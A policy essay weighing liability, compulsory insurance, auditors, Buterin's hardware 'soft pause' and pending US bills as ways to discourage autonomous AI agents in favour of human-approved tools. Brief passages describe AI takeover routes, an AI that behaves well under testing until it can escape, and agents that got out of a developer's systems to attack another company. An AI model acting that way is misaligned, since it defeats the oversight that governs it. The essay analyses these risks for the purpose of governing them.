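A ban also can't deter people who don't know about it. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it. A company that hasn't noticed the change will run its agents as before. The largest developers do notice, but they carry on with far less cover than the lawsuits against them might cost. Withdrawing cover therefore mostly restricts small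 companies that have to show their customers proof of insurance.

Insurers may also come back. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, law professors cited by CSIS, expect worries about insuring AI to prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will probably develop, as it did for hacking. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes insurers responding to the new risk.

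Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would in effect decide, action by action, what an agent may do. But if software makes those decisions, the agent is still not a tool, because no person has approved its actions.

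CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) so that insurers have reliable evidence about AI. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for the CSIS research. CSIS also wants insurance to speed up AI adoption, so supporters of the tool-only norm might welcome a prohibition that CSIS calls harmful, at least if it applied only to agents.

### The case that this is licensing

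A legislature could ban frontier agents without admitting it by requiring developers to hold $10 billion of insurance cover for each one. Trout expects the insurance market to fail much above $500 million, so no developer could comply, and officials would never have to refuse anyone.

A legislature could also do this by accident. Insurance Europe's *Compulsory insurance* (2017), from the European insurers' trade body, argued that compulsory liability insurance for robots and AI would not work because insurers lacked data and the risks varied too much. Insurers know more now, but a law requiring them to cover catastrophes could still run into the same problem.

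A disguised license can be worse than an open one. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model under the July bill, the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. An insurer that declines to renew a policy may not have to give the developer a hearing or much explanation. CSIS acknowledges that insurers aren't democratically accountable and don't have to look beyond their own losses to the public interest.

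The cost would also fall unevenly. If the premium were 10% of the insured amount, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but twice the revenue of a startup that takes in $100 million. Trout suggests that if his requirement also applied to smaller developers, the required cover could depend on how much they do. If it were proportional to revenue, the startup would need only $10 million of cover, at $1 million a year. But its agent might still be able to do $10 billion of harm, and the insurance would then pay only 0.1% of victims' losses.

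Developers of open-weight models would have an even harder time. Weil proposes that insurers reassess a developer when it releases its model's weights. If the premium then gets too high, the developer can't recall the copies, whereas it could withdraw a model it hosted itself. It might have to keep buying insurance for years for a model that earns it nothing. Volunteers who write a free agent like OpenClaw may have no revenue to pay for insurance.

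Weil would probably accept this result. He considers it "the system working" if a company has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium. He has a point, since a model that nobody can withdraw after release may be more dangerous. But free software can benefit millions of people who pay its developers nothing, and the premium reflects only the harm. Insurance could therefore drive out an open-weight project that does more good than harm, and leave the market to companies that charge for access.

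Those companies might also own the insurer, if they formed the mutual that Trout prefers. A newcomer would then need permission to compete from an insurer owned by its competitors, and might have to show its model to engineers on loan from them. Trout also warns that under negligence law a monopoly insurer may prefer to keep safety standards low, because a higher standard would make more of its customers liable. The insurer could then make it hard for newcomers to get coverage while demanding little of the companies it already covers.

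### Prices instead of vetoes

The objection that compulsory insurance is licensing in disguise is much weaker if several insurers compete. Suppose each insurer wrongly refuses to cover 10% of safe agents. A single insurer would keep one safe agent in ten off the market, while five insurers judging independently would all refuse only one in 100,000.

Competition also helps dangerous agents get insured. If each insurer wrongly accepts a dangerous agent 10% of the time, and five insurers decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 41%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that an insurer that makes this mistake may have to pay for it. Real insurers copy each other's wording and rely on the same data, so having five of them would probably do less good, and less harm, than these numbers suggest.

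Defenders can also point out that a firm can still deploy its agent under a high premium if the agent earns enough, whereas a refused license would stop it regardless. A $100 million premium would stop the firm in the example, whose agent earns $40 million a year more than a tool, but not a firm whose agent earned $150 million more. If the premium matches the expected harm, society probably gains from letting the second agent through.

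Under Weil's plan, no official would have to judge a model either. The minimum insurance cover would still be a political choice, but it would be the same for every developer in the same circumstances, so officials would have less chance to favor one company over another.

Insurers may also have better incentives than officials. The public blames an official who approves a dangerous product, but seldom notices the useful products that an overcautious official keeps off the market. Weil argues that an insurer loses money from either mistake, because it pays claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much.

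This reply works well for a market like car insurance but mostly fails for Trout's single insurer, which can overcharge without losing customers to a rival. Competing insurers are also least likely for the largest disasters, since hardly any insurer wants to sell that much cover.

But smaller policies might be enough to favor tools. At the prices Trout heard from insurers, requiring $400 million in coverage could make the firm in the example choose the tool, if insuring a tool cost almost nothing. Several insurers might be willing to sell that much coverage. They could then push the firm toward tools without any one insurer having a veto, though the policy would cover only a small part of a $10 billion disaster.

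### What would tip a scheme either way

The amount of cover required matters most. A legislature that wanted to avoid a disguised ban could require less cover than several insurers already sell, and suspend the requirement whenever fewer than, say, three insurers offered it. But insurers might all leave the market because they had learned that agents were more dangerous than they thought, and the suspension would then let developers go uninsured when cover was most needed.

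A scheme is also less like a license if developers can comply without buying insurance. Shipowners have to show that they can pay for oil spills in US waters, and after Congress tightened the requirement in 1990, new kinds of cover and guarantees emerged to meet it. An AI law could accept a bond, a cash deposit or proof of large assets. Trout's rule against developers insuring themselves would remove the main way to avoid a hostile insurer. But allowing self-insurance would help Google far more than a startup, and would do little for the developers who most need an alternative.

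The law could require insurers to accept every developer, the way many car insurers must accept every driver. Insurers would need to be free to charge reckless developers very high premiums, or careful developers would end up subsidizing them. A premium that no developer could afford would amount to a refusal, so somebody would have to review the prices. Weil wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Disclosure would also help a rejected developer show another insurer, or a court, where the first insurer went wrong.

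The most important choice in designing an audit is whether a developer may go ahead until somebody stops it. An audit is also less like a license if orders to stop expire, the reasons for them are public, and developers can appeal quickly. A court can treat a certificate as one piece of evidence, as in Connecticut, or presume that a certified developer isn't liable, as under the Ohio bill. Stronger protection from liability makes it harder for a developer to stay in business without a certificate.

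Lawmakers can also exempt small developers. The July FRONTIER Act would apply its heavier duties only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI over three years, and its IVO requirement only to much bigger ones. These thresholds would exempt nearly all startups and volunteers, but also anyone who builds an Automaton on someone else's model.

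## Which of these routes can defensive accelerationism accept?

Supporters of defensive accelerationism (d/acc) may still reject an insurance scheme or an audit that doesn't become a license, because they have other objections to central control. Buterin has endorsed liability and has a much more drastic fallback if it proves too weak.

### The case against the center

Buterin argues that a central authority may itself be the source of the danger, as he thinks it may have been with Covid. He adds that compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash that could last for decades. He also sees control as a matter of degree, and considers it a mild but harmful form of control when makers of food or vaccines resist public scrutiny.

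Buterin also complains that rules are "overfitted" to the technology of their day. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Critics called it a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because the threshold exempted all but the most powerful models, but he later decided that the threshold was the problem. DeepSeek v3, among the best models at the end of 2024, cost only $6 million to train, and other developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would require verifiers only for developers that had spent $10 billion on AI, could go out of date in the same way, and so could a legal definition of an autonomous agent.

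He also expects governments to exempt their militaries, and companies that work closely with them, from any safety rule. A ban on agents would then not cover the ones he fears most. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons suggests he is right to worry.

### Why liability fits

Buterin thinks liability avoids overfitting to particular technologies, because a court can ask who did the harm without needing a list of dangerous designs. He admits that liability doesn't reach militaries and others who are above the law.

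He calls liability "naturally d/acc-friendly" because it gives people everywhere a reason to pay for defenses. He lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a super-plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Better security, air filters and ways of checking claims would each make one of these harder. Taiwan has experimented with liability for false advertising, which he sees as a way to encourage defenses against manipulation.

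His most unusual proposal is to hold the owners of hacked equipment liable. Suppose a laboratory worth $50 million has a machine that makes DNA, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that an AI will hijack it to make a deadly virus. If the laboratory is liable, its expected loss is $50,000 a year. Better security costs $30,000 a year and prevents 90% of hijackings, which reduces the expected loss by $45,000, so the laboratory buys it. A laboratory worth $10 million would save only $9,000 and wouldn't buy it. The judgment-proof problem therefore applies to equipment owners too.

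A big advantage of the rule over suing developers is that it gives the laboratory the same reason to lock its machine whether the attacker is a startup, an anonymous Automaton or a foreign army. This partly answers Buterin's worry about militaries, because their targets would be harder to attack even if no court could punish the militaries themselves.

But it also punishes people who have just been hacked. If OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's servers to cause a catastrophe, Hugging Face might have had to pay for it. Limiting the rule to owners who neglected basic security would be fairer, though Buterin doesn't say whether he would limit it that way. He warns against imposing liability everywhere, because "the little guy" should be free to innovate without fear of lawsuits. That seems a good reason to exempt someone whose home router gets hijacked.

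If the rule worked well, it would also weaken the case for a tool-only norm, because agents could do less damage against better defenses.

### Insurance and verifiers

Buterin's 2025 essay doesn't discuss compulsory insurance or independent verification organizations (IVOs), so his view of them is a matter of inference.

He would probably tolerate an insurance mandate if many insurers competed and small projects were exempt. Insurers revise their prices every year, so their rules should go out of date more slowly than a threshold in a statute. Trout's single insurer, owned by the leading developers, seems to fit d/acc's principles much less well.

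Monitoring could be another obstacle. Buterin worries that developers held liable would watch their customers, and an insurer that continuously scanned its customers' systems would do something similar. He might prefer zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A business could perhaps prove, without handing over its logs, that nobody had switched its agent to full auto-approval.

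The evidence on IVOs is a little more direct. MEXC's *Can 'AI safety' be used as a global dominance tool?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Buterin objected to leading companies like Anthropic deciding which safety measures are suitable, because the strongest companies would then write the rules. The same objection would apply to an IVO that a developer chooses and pays, and to a technical standard written mainly by the big labs. Giving the choice to a government agency would revive his worry about central control.

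He has suggested a different check for AI that helps an organization make decisions. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* describes an open market in which developers contribute competing models, anyone can demand a spot check, and a human jury judges the result. Something like this might work for IVOs. In the earlier example, an IVO had reason to be honest only if being lenient gave it more than a 5% chance each year of losing its license. Letting outsiders demand checks could raise that chance without a large agency, though the jury would still need access to a developer's secrets.

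### Norms without a center

A norm against building agents suits d/acc's politics best because it has no central authority that someone could capture. It also fits what Buterin wrote in 2023: "We need active human intention to choose the directions that we want." He didn't expect the pursuit of profit alone to lead to those directions.

He has also said that individuals may reasonably refuse to take part. Some AI safety supporters urge employees who think their company is building something that could end the world to quit and tell the public why. This plan is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he presented SURA as one option. The less confrontational options were to work entirely on projects that benefit society or to leave the field with dignity.

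But Buterin doubts that restraint can last. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that when a society tries to slow technology without totalitarian control, whoever "cheats" most in plausibly deniable ways gets ahead. He was writing about slowing progress in general, but the argument fits the tool-only norm well, since a developer can cheat by calling a 200-step plan one action. He allows that restraint sometimes works for a while, and cites nuclear non-proliferation. But non-proliferation relies on treaties and inspectors, so it is weak evidence that a norm would work on its own.

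### A switch for the world's data centers

If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

In the more advanced version, manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The hardware would need new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and would stop if any of the three refused to sign. Laptops and phones would keep working, which is presumably why he doesn't aim for 100%.

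The signatures would not name a particular machine, so the same three would work for every data center in the world. The bodies could not keep one company running while they shut down its rival. A legal order to shut down, by contrast, could easily include exceptions for militaries. Buterin suggests the chip could also require proof that the signatures were on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. That would stop the bodies from secretly passing signatures to a favorite. Inspectors could check machines at random for tampering.

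He thinks the switch would do developers little harm until somebody used it. It should also stay relevant as AI changes, because computing power has mattered in every generation so far. He expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer hardware.

Buterin hasn't abandoned the idea. In March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centers, Buterin replied that being able to cut computing power by 90–99% would be better (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*).

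### Is that central control after all?

This scheme is a central ban by the test for a license. Every industrial data center would need permission each week, more often than a nuclear plant has to renew its license. Any of three bodies could refuse, the hardware would enforce the refusal, and nobody could turn to a different authority.

The bodies would decide only whether industrial AI runs, not who runs it, so a corrupt official couldn't sell permission to a friend. This guards against favoritism but not against blackmail, because a government that controlled one of the bodies could threaten to switch off everyone's data centers.

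Suppose each body has an independent 5% chance in a given year of refusing to sign for a bad reason. There is then a 14% chance that at least one refuses and stops the world's industrial AI. If two refusals were needed, the chance would fall below 1%. Now suppose a real emergency arrives and each body has a 60% chance of recognizing it. The chance of a pause is 94% if one refusal is enough and 65% if two are needed. Buterin's version accepts more false alarms in return for a better chance of stopping a disaster.

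A pause would also hurt some countries more than others. A country with plenty of older chips would lose less than one that had just replaced them. An army that made its own chips could leave out the lock, and inspectors might have trouble getting onto its bases.

The switch also doesn't favor tools over agents. If the AI used by the customer comparing electricity tariffs ran in a data center, she would lose it whether it was a tool or an agent. Hospitals and businesses would lose theirs too, so the three bodies might hesitate to use the switch even when they should.

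### Too slow, or too cautious?

The criticism of his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling was that building defenses is enough only if strong AI is far off, say fifty years away. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the argument goes, people also have to slow the dangerous work, which means regulations that upset powerful people. Buterin conceded that he had offered no specific way to do this, and proposed liability and the soft pause in response.

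He also concedes that both are "only temporary stopgaps", because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. They are meant to allow time to develop cyber-defense, bio-defense and defenses against manipulation. But he is counting on AI to help build those defenses, and during a pause the builders would have only 1–10% of the world's computing power.

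Even the stopgaps may arrive too late. California's suit against OpenAI has barely begun, and it could take years to produce a precedent. Hardware locks face a worse delay. Suppose the world's stock of industrial AI hardware doubles every year, every new chip has a lock starting tomorrow, and the old chips keep running. Locked chips would make up 90% of the total only after about three years and four months, and 99% after more than six and a half years. In November, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year.

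Governments could shut down the older hardware in other ways. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he isn't an expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. That would be quicker than waiting for new chips, but governments could exempt their own data centers, which is what Buterin designed the lock to prevent.

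Guillaume Verdon, founder of the hardware startup Extropic, challenges d/acc from the other side. He promotes effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the name Beff Jezos, and debated Buterin in March 2026 in the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. The show summarizes the e/acc position as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". Someone who believes that would see a switch that can stop nearly all industrial AI as a threat to progress.

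Buterin accepts part of this, writing in 2025 that the costs of delaying technology and growth are hard to overstate. In the debate, according to Coinlive, he said he wasn't against artificial general intelligence (AGI) but thought reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four. He argued that more computing power can't speed up the kind of progress that involves people and respects their circumstances. The extra four years would matter a lot to his plan. In the hardware example, 6% of chips would still have no lock after four years, but less than 0.5% after eight.

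### What Buterin has said since

Buterin has become more open about a pause, but his opinion of the people who might run it has not improved. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, to which he had once donated, and warned that big political campaigns for AI safety could lead to authoritarianism or a global backlash. He may like the institute's policies better than its campaign, since its model bill relies on strict liability.

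In July he posted that he was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, according to RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026). He proposed that people agree in advance on warning signs, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. Agreed signs would help with the soft pause by making it harder for the three bodies to invent a reason for refusing to sign. He also admitted that humanity had no fully satisfactory plan for superintelligence.

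In his November essay, Buterin argues against Plan C, which the writer Scott Alexander defends. Under Plan C, safety-minded companies would race ahead, pause together just before AI became truly dangerous, make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before their rivals caught up. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone acted that way. Plan C fails this test because if several labs adopted it, each would see the others as a threat. The tool-only norm would probably pass, since no developer would need to race if all of them followed it.

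The essay also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) across different jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control all of them. This may not be his first choice, because he introduces the last part of the essay as what he would do if he worried more about superintelligence and open-weight models than he does.

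For now Buterin sympathizes with open-weight labs, in China and elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes his alternative as public access to models, with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Public access would spread power, which is a goal of d/acc, but it would make the tool-only norm harder to uphold because developers can't control how people run a model they have downloaded.

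## What do these routes miss, and would a central license or ban catch it?

It is hard to sue, insure or shame an army, a foreign lab, a company whose agents never leave its own servers, or someone who runs a downloaded model at home. Central rules would reach some of them, but the main proposals in Washington would still leave autonomous agents legal.

### Armies

Liability barely constrains militaries. Americans can sue their government over some injuries but not over wartime combat, and a foreign army is even harder to sue. Insurers also can't force the Pentagon to buy a policy.

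Abstention by a supplier has come closest, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. But the dispute didn't keep the company's AI tools out of combat. The military used them in the war on Iran and may have continued to after the dispute, according to Capitol Releases.

Congress has more leverage over the military than a supplier does. Senate Democrats want to write limits on military AI into the annual defense bill, which sets policy for the Pentagon and authorizes its spending. Buterin is probably right that governments will exempt their own militaries where they can, but Congress is also the only body discussed so far that could order the American military to keep a person in charge of its agents. Neither Congress nor a court can give that order to a foreign army.

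### Labs that no American court can reach

If a Chinese lab releases a model and an American business turns it into an agent, a victim will struggle to collect anything from the lab. A report of November 20, 2026, by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American startups and large companies are already adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using them. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

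Holding the deployer liable works best here, because Airbnb can be found and has assets to pay damages. Holding only the developer liable could make things worse. Suppose an American agent costs a business $100,000 a year. A Chinese model would cost $90,000 to run, but its results would be worth $15,000 less, so the business buys the American one. If developer liability adds $20,000 to the American price, the business switches to the Chinese model and still has an agent. If the deployer instead owes the $20,000 in expected damages whichever model it uses, it has no reason to switch. A tool also becomes more attractive relative to both agents.

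Deployer liability still can't cover a disaster larger than the deployer, though, and the lab that could have made the model safer pays nothing.

### Anonymous users

No deployer is responsible for an anonymous user of an open-weight model. Server companies and payment networks come closest to stopping such a person, but they can't stop someone who runs the model on their own computer and never has it pay for anything.

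Buterin's better defenses would reduce the harm from autonomous agents without persuading anyone to use a tool instead. A license wouldn't do much better. It could stop an American developer from publishing its next model, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have, and it wouldn't bind a Chinese lab.

### Agents that never leave the building

California could sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face because the agents got out of OpenAI's systems. If an agent stays inside its owner's systems and only speeds up the owner's research, no outsider has an injury to sue over. Yet faster research is one of the strongest reasons for a developer to build agents.

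Outsiders may not know what AI systems a company is running. ARI and its allies complained to the Senate in September that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. An insurer or auditor could ask for the logs, but today they can see them only if the company agrees.

Two milder proposals would at least supply information. ARI wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST center that runs the agent program, to track how well AI systems develop their successors (Office of Rep. Whitesides). Neither proposal would let officials refuse anything, but a firm is more likely to hold back if it can see that its rivals are doing so, and at present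 it can't see inside their research departments.

### Disasters with nobody left to sue

A lawsuit needs a surviving victim, a working court and a defendant with money. Weil's punitive damages for near misses come closest to solving this problem because a court can act before the disaster, but they fail when near misses are rare.

A license has a large advantage over liability because its effect doesn't depend on the developer's assets or the size of the harm. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and government testers could spot and block 70% of the agents capable of causing it. The chance would fall to 0.3%, whether the developer is worth $2 million or $2 billion, and whether the harm would be $10 billion or $10 trillion.

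But the testers would have to recognize the danger in advance. An AI that behaved well until it saw a chance to escape would probably pass their tests, just as it would avoid near misses.

### Five central proposals

Aguirre proposes that governments cap computing power. Three of the other proposals date from the two weeks before December 5, 2026. The harshest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled earlier, on September 23, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

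| Proposal | What it would do | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute caps | Limit the computing power that developers may use | Aguirre's 2025 proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies and set binding safety standards | House discussion draft |
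| Amodei's plan | Add testing, inspectors and a speed limit on AI that builds AI | An essay, with no bill attached |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Require a federal permit for work on "advanced" AI | House bill, not passed |

This Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses. That should help, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass, and his administration has preferred lawsuits to new rules.

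### Caps on computing power

A cap on training compute limits how capable a model can get, not how it behaves. Of the three properties in Aguirre's definition of AGI, it mainly restricts intelligence and doesn't restrict autonomy. The Automaton could keep running on any model below the cap. Nor would the cap stop a developer from running hundreds of copies of a permitted model at once. To prevent that, a government would also need to limit the computing power used to run models.

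The cap could still help the tool-only norm indirectly. If each new generation of models improves agents more than tools, slower progress would make the temptation to switch to agents grow more slowly. But some very capable tools, which Aguirre would welcome, might need more computing power than the law allowed.

A fixed cap on training also restricts less as methods improve. Suppose a law limits training to 10²⁷ calculations, and each year developers need half as many calculations to reach the same ability. After three years, a developer at the limit could build a system that would have taken 8 × 10²⁷ calculations when the law passed.

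The SAFE AI Act would be more flexible. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the obvious input. CAISI could presumably tighten such a limit without waiting for Congress. That would partly answer Buterin's complaint that rules go out of date, but only by giving officials more discretion.

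### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act is the closest of these to an ordinary license. Private verifiers would do the testing, and the government would decide whether the developer could release the model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

The approval would apply to tools as well as agents. A strict official could refuse to approve agents or insist on human approval of their actions, but a licensing system would not have to do either. A license might weaken the norm against autonomous agents, because customers and juries could take federal approval as a sign that an agent is safe enough. A developer accused of recklessness for selling agents could reply that the government had examined and approved its agent.

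Requiring approval only before a model's release would also miss internal use, because a developer could use an unapproved agent for its own research for months.

### Inspectors inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by having government evaluators test models before a company deploys them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

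Having inspectors inside AI companies could matter more to supporters of the norm than the tests. An outsider can check whether a product has an approval button, but not whether a developer's own staff click it after every step or once for a 200-step plan. An evaluator with access to the logs could see which they do. CAISI could then require a level of human oversight and have some chance of noticing when a company ignored the requirement. Like an insurer, a central authority would still have to decide what counts as oversight.

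The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts considered a step intended whenever a person had approved it, this rule would favor tools over autonomous agents. But it wouldn't help against a developer too poor to pay.

It is also the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties. One sponsor, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, wants an "outside set of eyes" on developers' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would impose civil penalties for violations and allow states to adopt stronger rules.

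Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three but think it would start too late. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost at once, but most other provisions would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to comply. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months, so by then inspectors might face agents very different from the ones Congress had in mind.

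### A speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers what he calls an early outline of a law. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of frontier AI development, including the power to block risky training. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and thinks careful developers can build it safely.

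The speed limit is the part most relevant to agents. It would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and has delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks.

By a rough calculation, a 75-day wait might reduce the work a company's researchers get done by 14%, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by under 3%. Suppose the company finishes a stronger model every 180 days, and each one lets its researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the last. With no wait, they do the equivalent of 270 days of work at the old speed. With a 75-day wait, they work 75 days at the old speed and 105 at the new one, which is equivalent to about 233 days at the old speed.

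So the legal version would slow the race noticeably without stopping it, and older agents would keep working throughout. It might still reduce what a developer gives up by sticking to tools, since its rivals' advantage would compound more slowly. But Amodei runs a company that sells agents, and his plan does not include ending those sales.

### Permits and prison

The Ban Superintelligence Act would go much further. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit system that would require AI labs to open their data centers and software to the new department. The worst offenders could get 20 years in prison, and employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. AI engineers have never had professional licenses, but the threat of a work ban would give them a similar reason to fear losing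 the right to practice.

Even this bill wouldn't ban agents as such. An ordinary office agent is not a superintelligence, and a developer with a permit could presumably build such an agent. The secretary would have complete authority to define "advanced" AI and could change the threshold as technology improved. A secretary who supported the tool-only norm could use that authority to restrict agents, and the next secretary could lift those restrictions.

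It isn't clear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

### What a central rule does better

A central rule applies to every domestic firm at once. In the two-firm game, a law that made both firms build tools would raise each one's profit from $6 billion a year to $10 billion. Neither would have to trust the other, and no court would have to set damages high enough to change what they build. The firms also wouldn't need an agreement among themselves, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear.

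*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) makes a similar argument for legally requiring independent monitors at every AI company. The companies that volunteer for inspection are probably not the ones that most need it. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, slows Anthropic a little but does not slow a careless rival.

But the existing bills would provide only part of this advantage, because they would require every firm to pass a test, not to build tools instead of agents. If agents pass, the firms would compete as before, with somewhat safer agents.

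### Capture and favoritism

The companies a regulator oversees have the most money and knowledge to use in shaping its rules. David Sacks, who would rather rely on existing liability law, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

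Sacks has some evidence on his side, since Anthropic, the company that campaigns hardest for regulation, drafted a bill that suited it. *Politico* published the draft in October, when Anthropic had been circulating it to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

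Sacks's objection about capture fits audits and embedded evaluators better than the speed limit, which would bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, but not a startup that builds on somebody else's model. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a large developer would hardly notice, while a startup might have to close unless the law exempted it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's plan, which suggests investors didn't expect it to do the company much harm, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

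Officials can also play favorites without industry's help. In August five Democratic senators, including Schiff, complained about the administration's voluntary reviews of new models. Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) calls the oversight unpredictable and the standards opaque. Schiff wants to put approval into law, which would at least give a rejected developer a statute to cite.

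Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better argument for Buterin's side. The government labeled the company a supply chain risk for refusing military work. If the government had also controlled licenses, it might have held up Anthropic's, and the company would have had to arm the military's agents or stop releasing models. A tool-only developer could face the same pressure if the military wanted agents.

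### Moving abroad

Strict rules might also drive developers out of the country, as restrictions on embryo editing have sent startups looking for clinics overseas. A frontier lab would find it harder to leave because it needs huge data centers and advanced chips, and the US restricts exports of those chips. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety. He welcomes a hotline that the White House has arranged with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline doesn't set a shared limit on agents.

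Customers can get around a country's rules much more easily than developers can. An American business that couldn't buy a licensed agent, or found it too expensive, could download a Chinese model and build its own agent. The House chairs would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and encourage American open models to replace them, but most businesses could still use Chinese ones. To prevent that, a government would have to control what people download and run on their own machines, which is the kind of power that made Buterin distrust central control.
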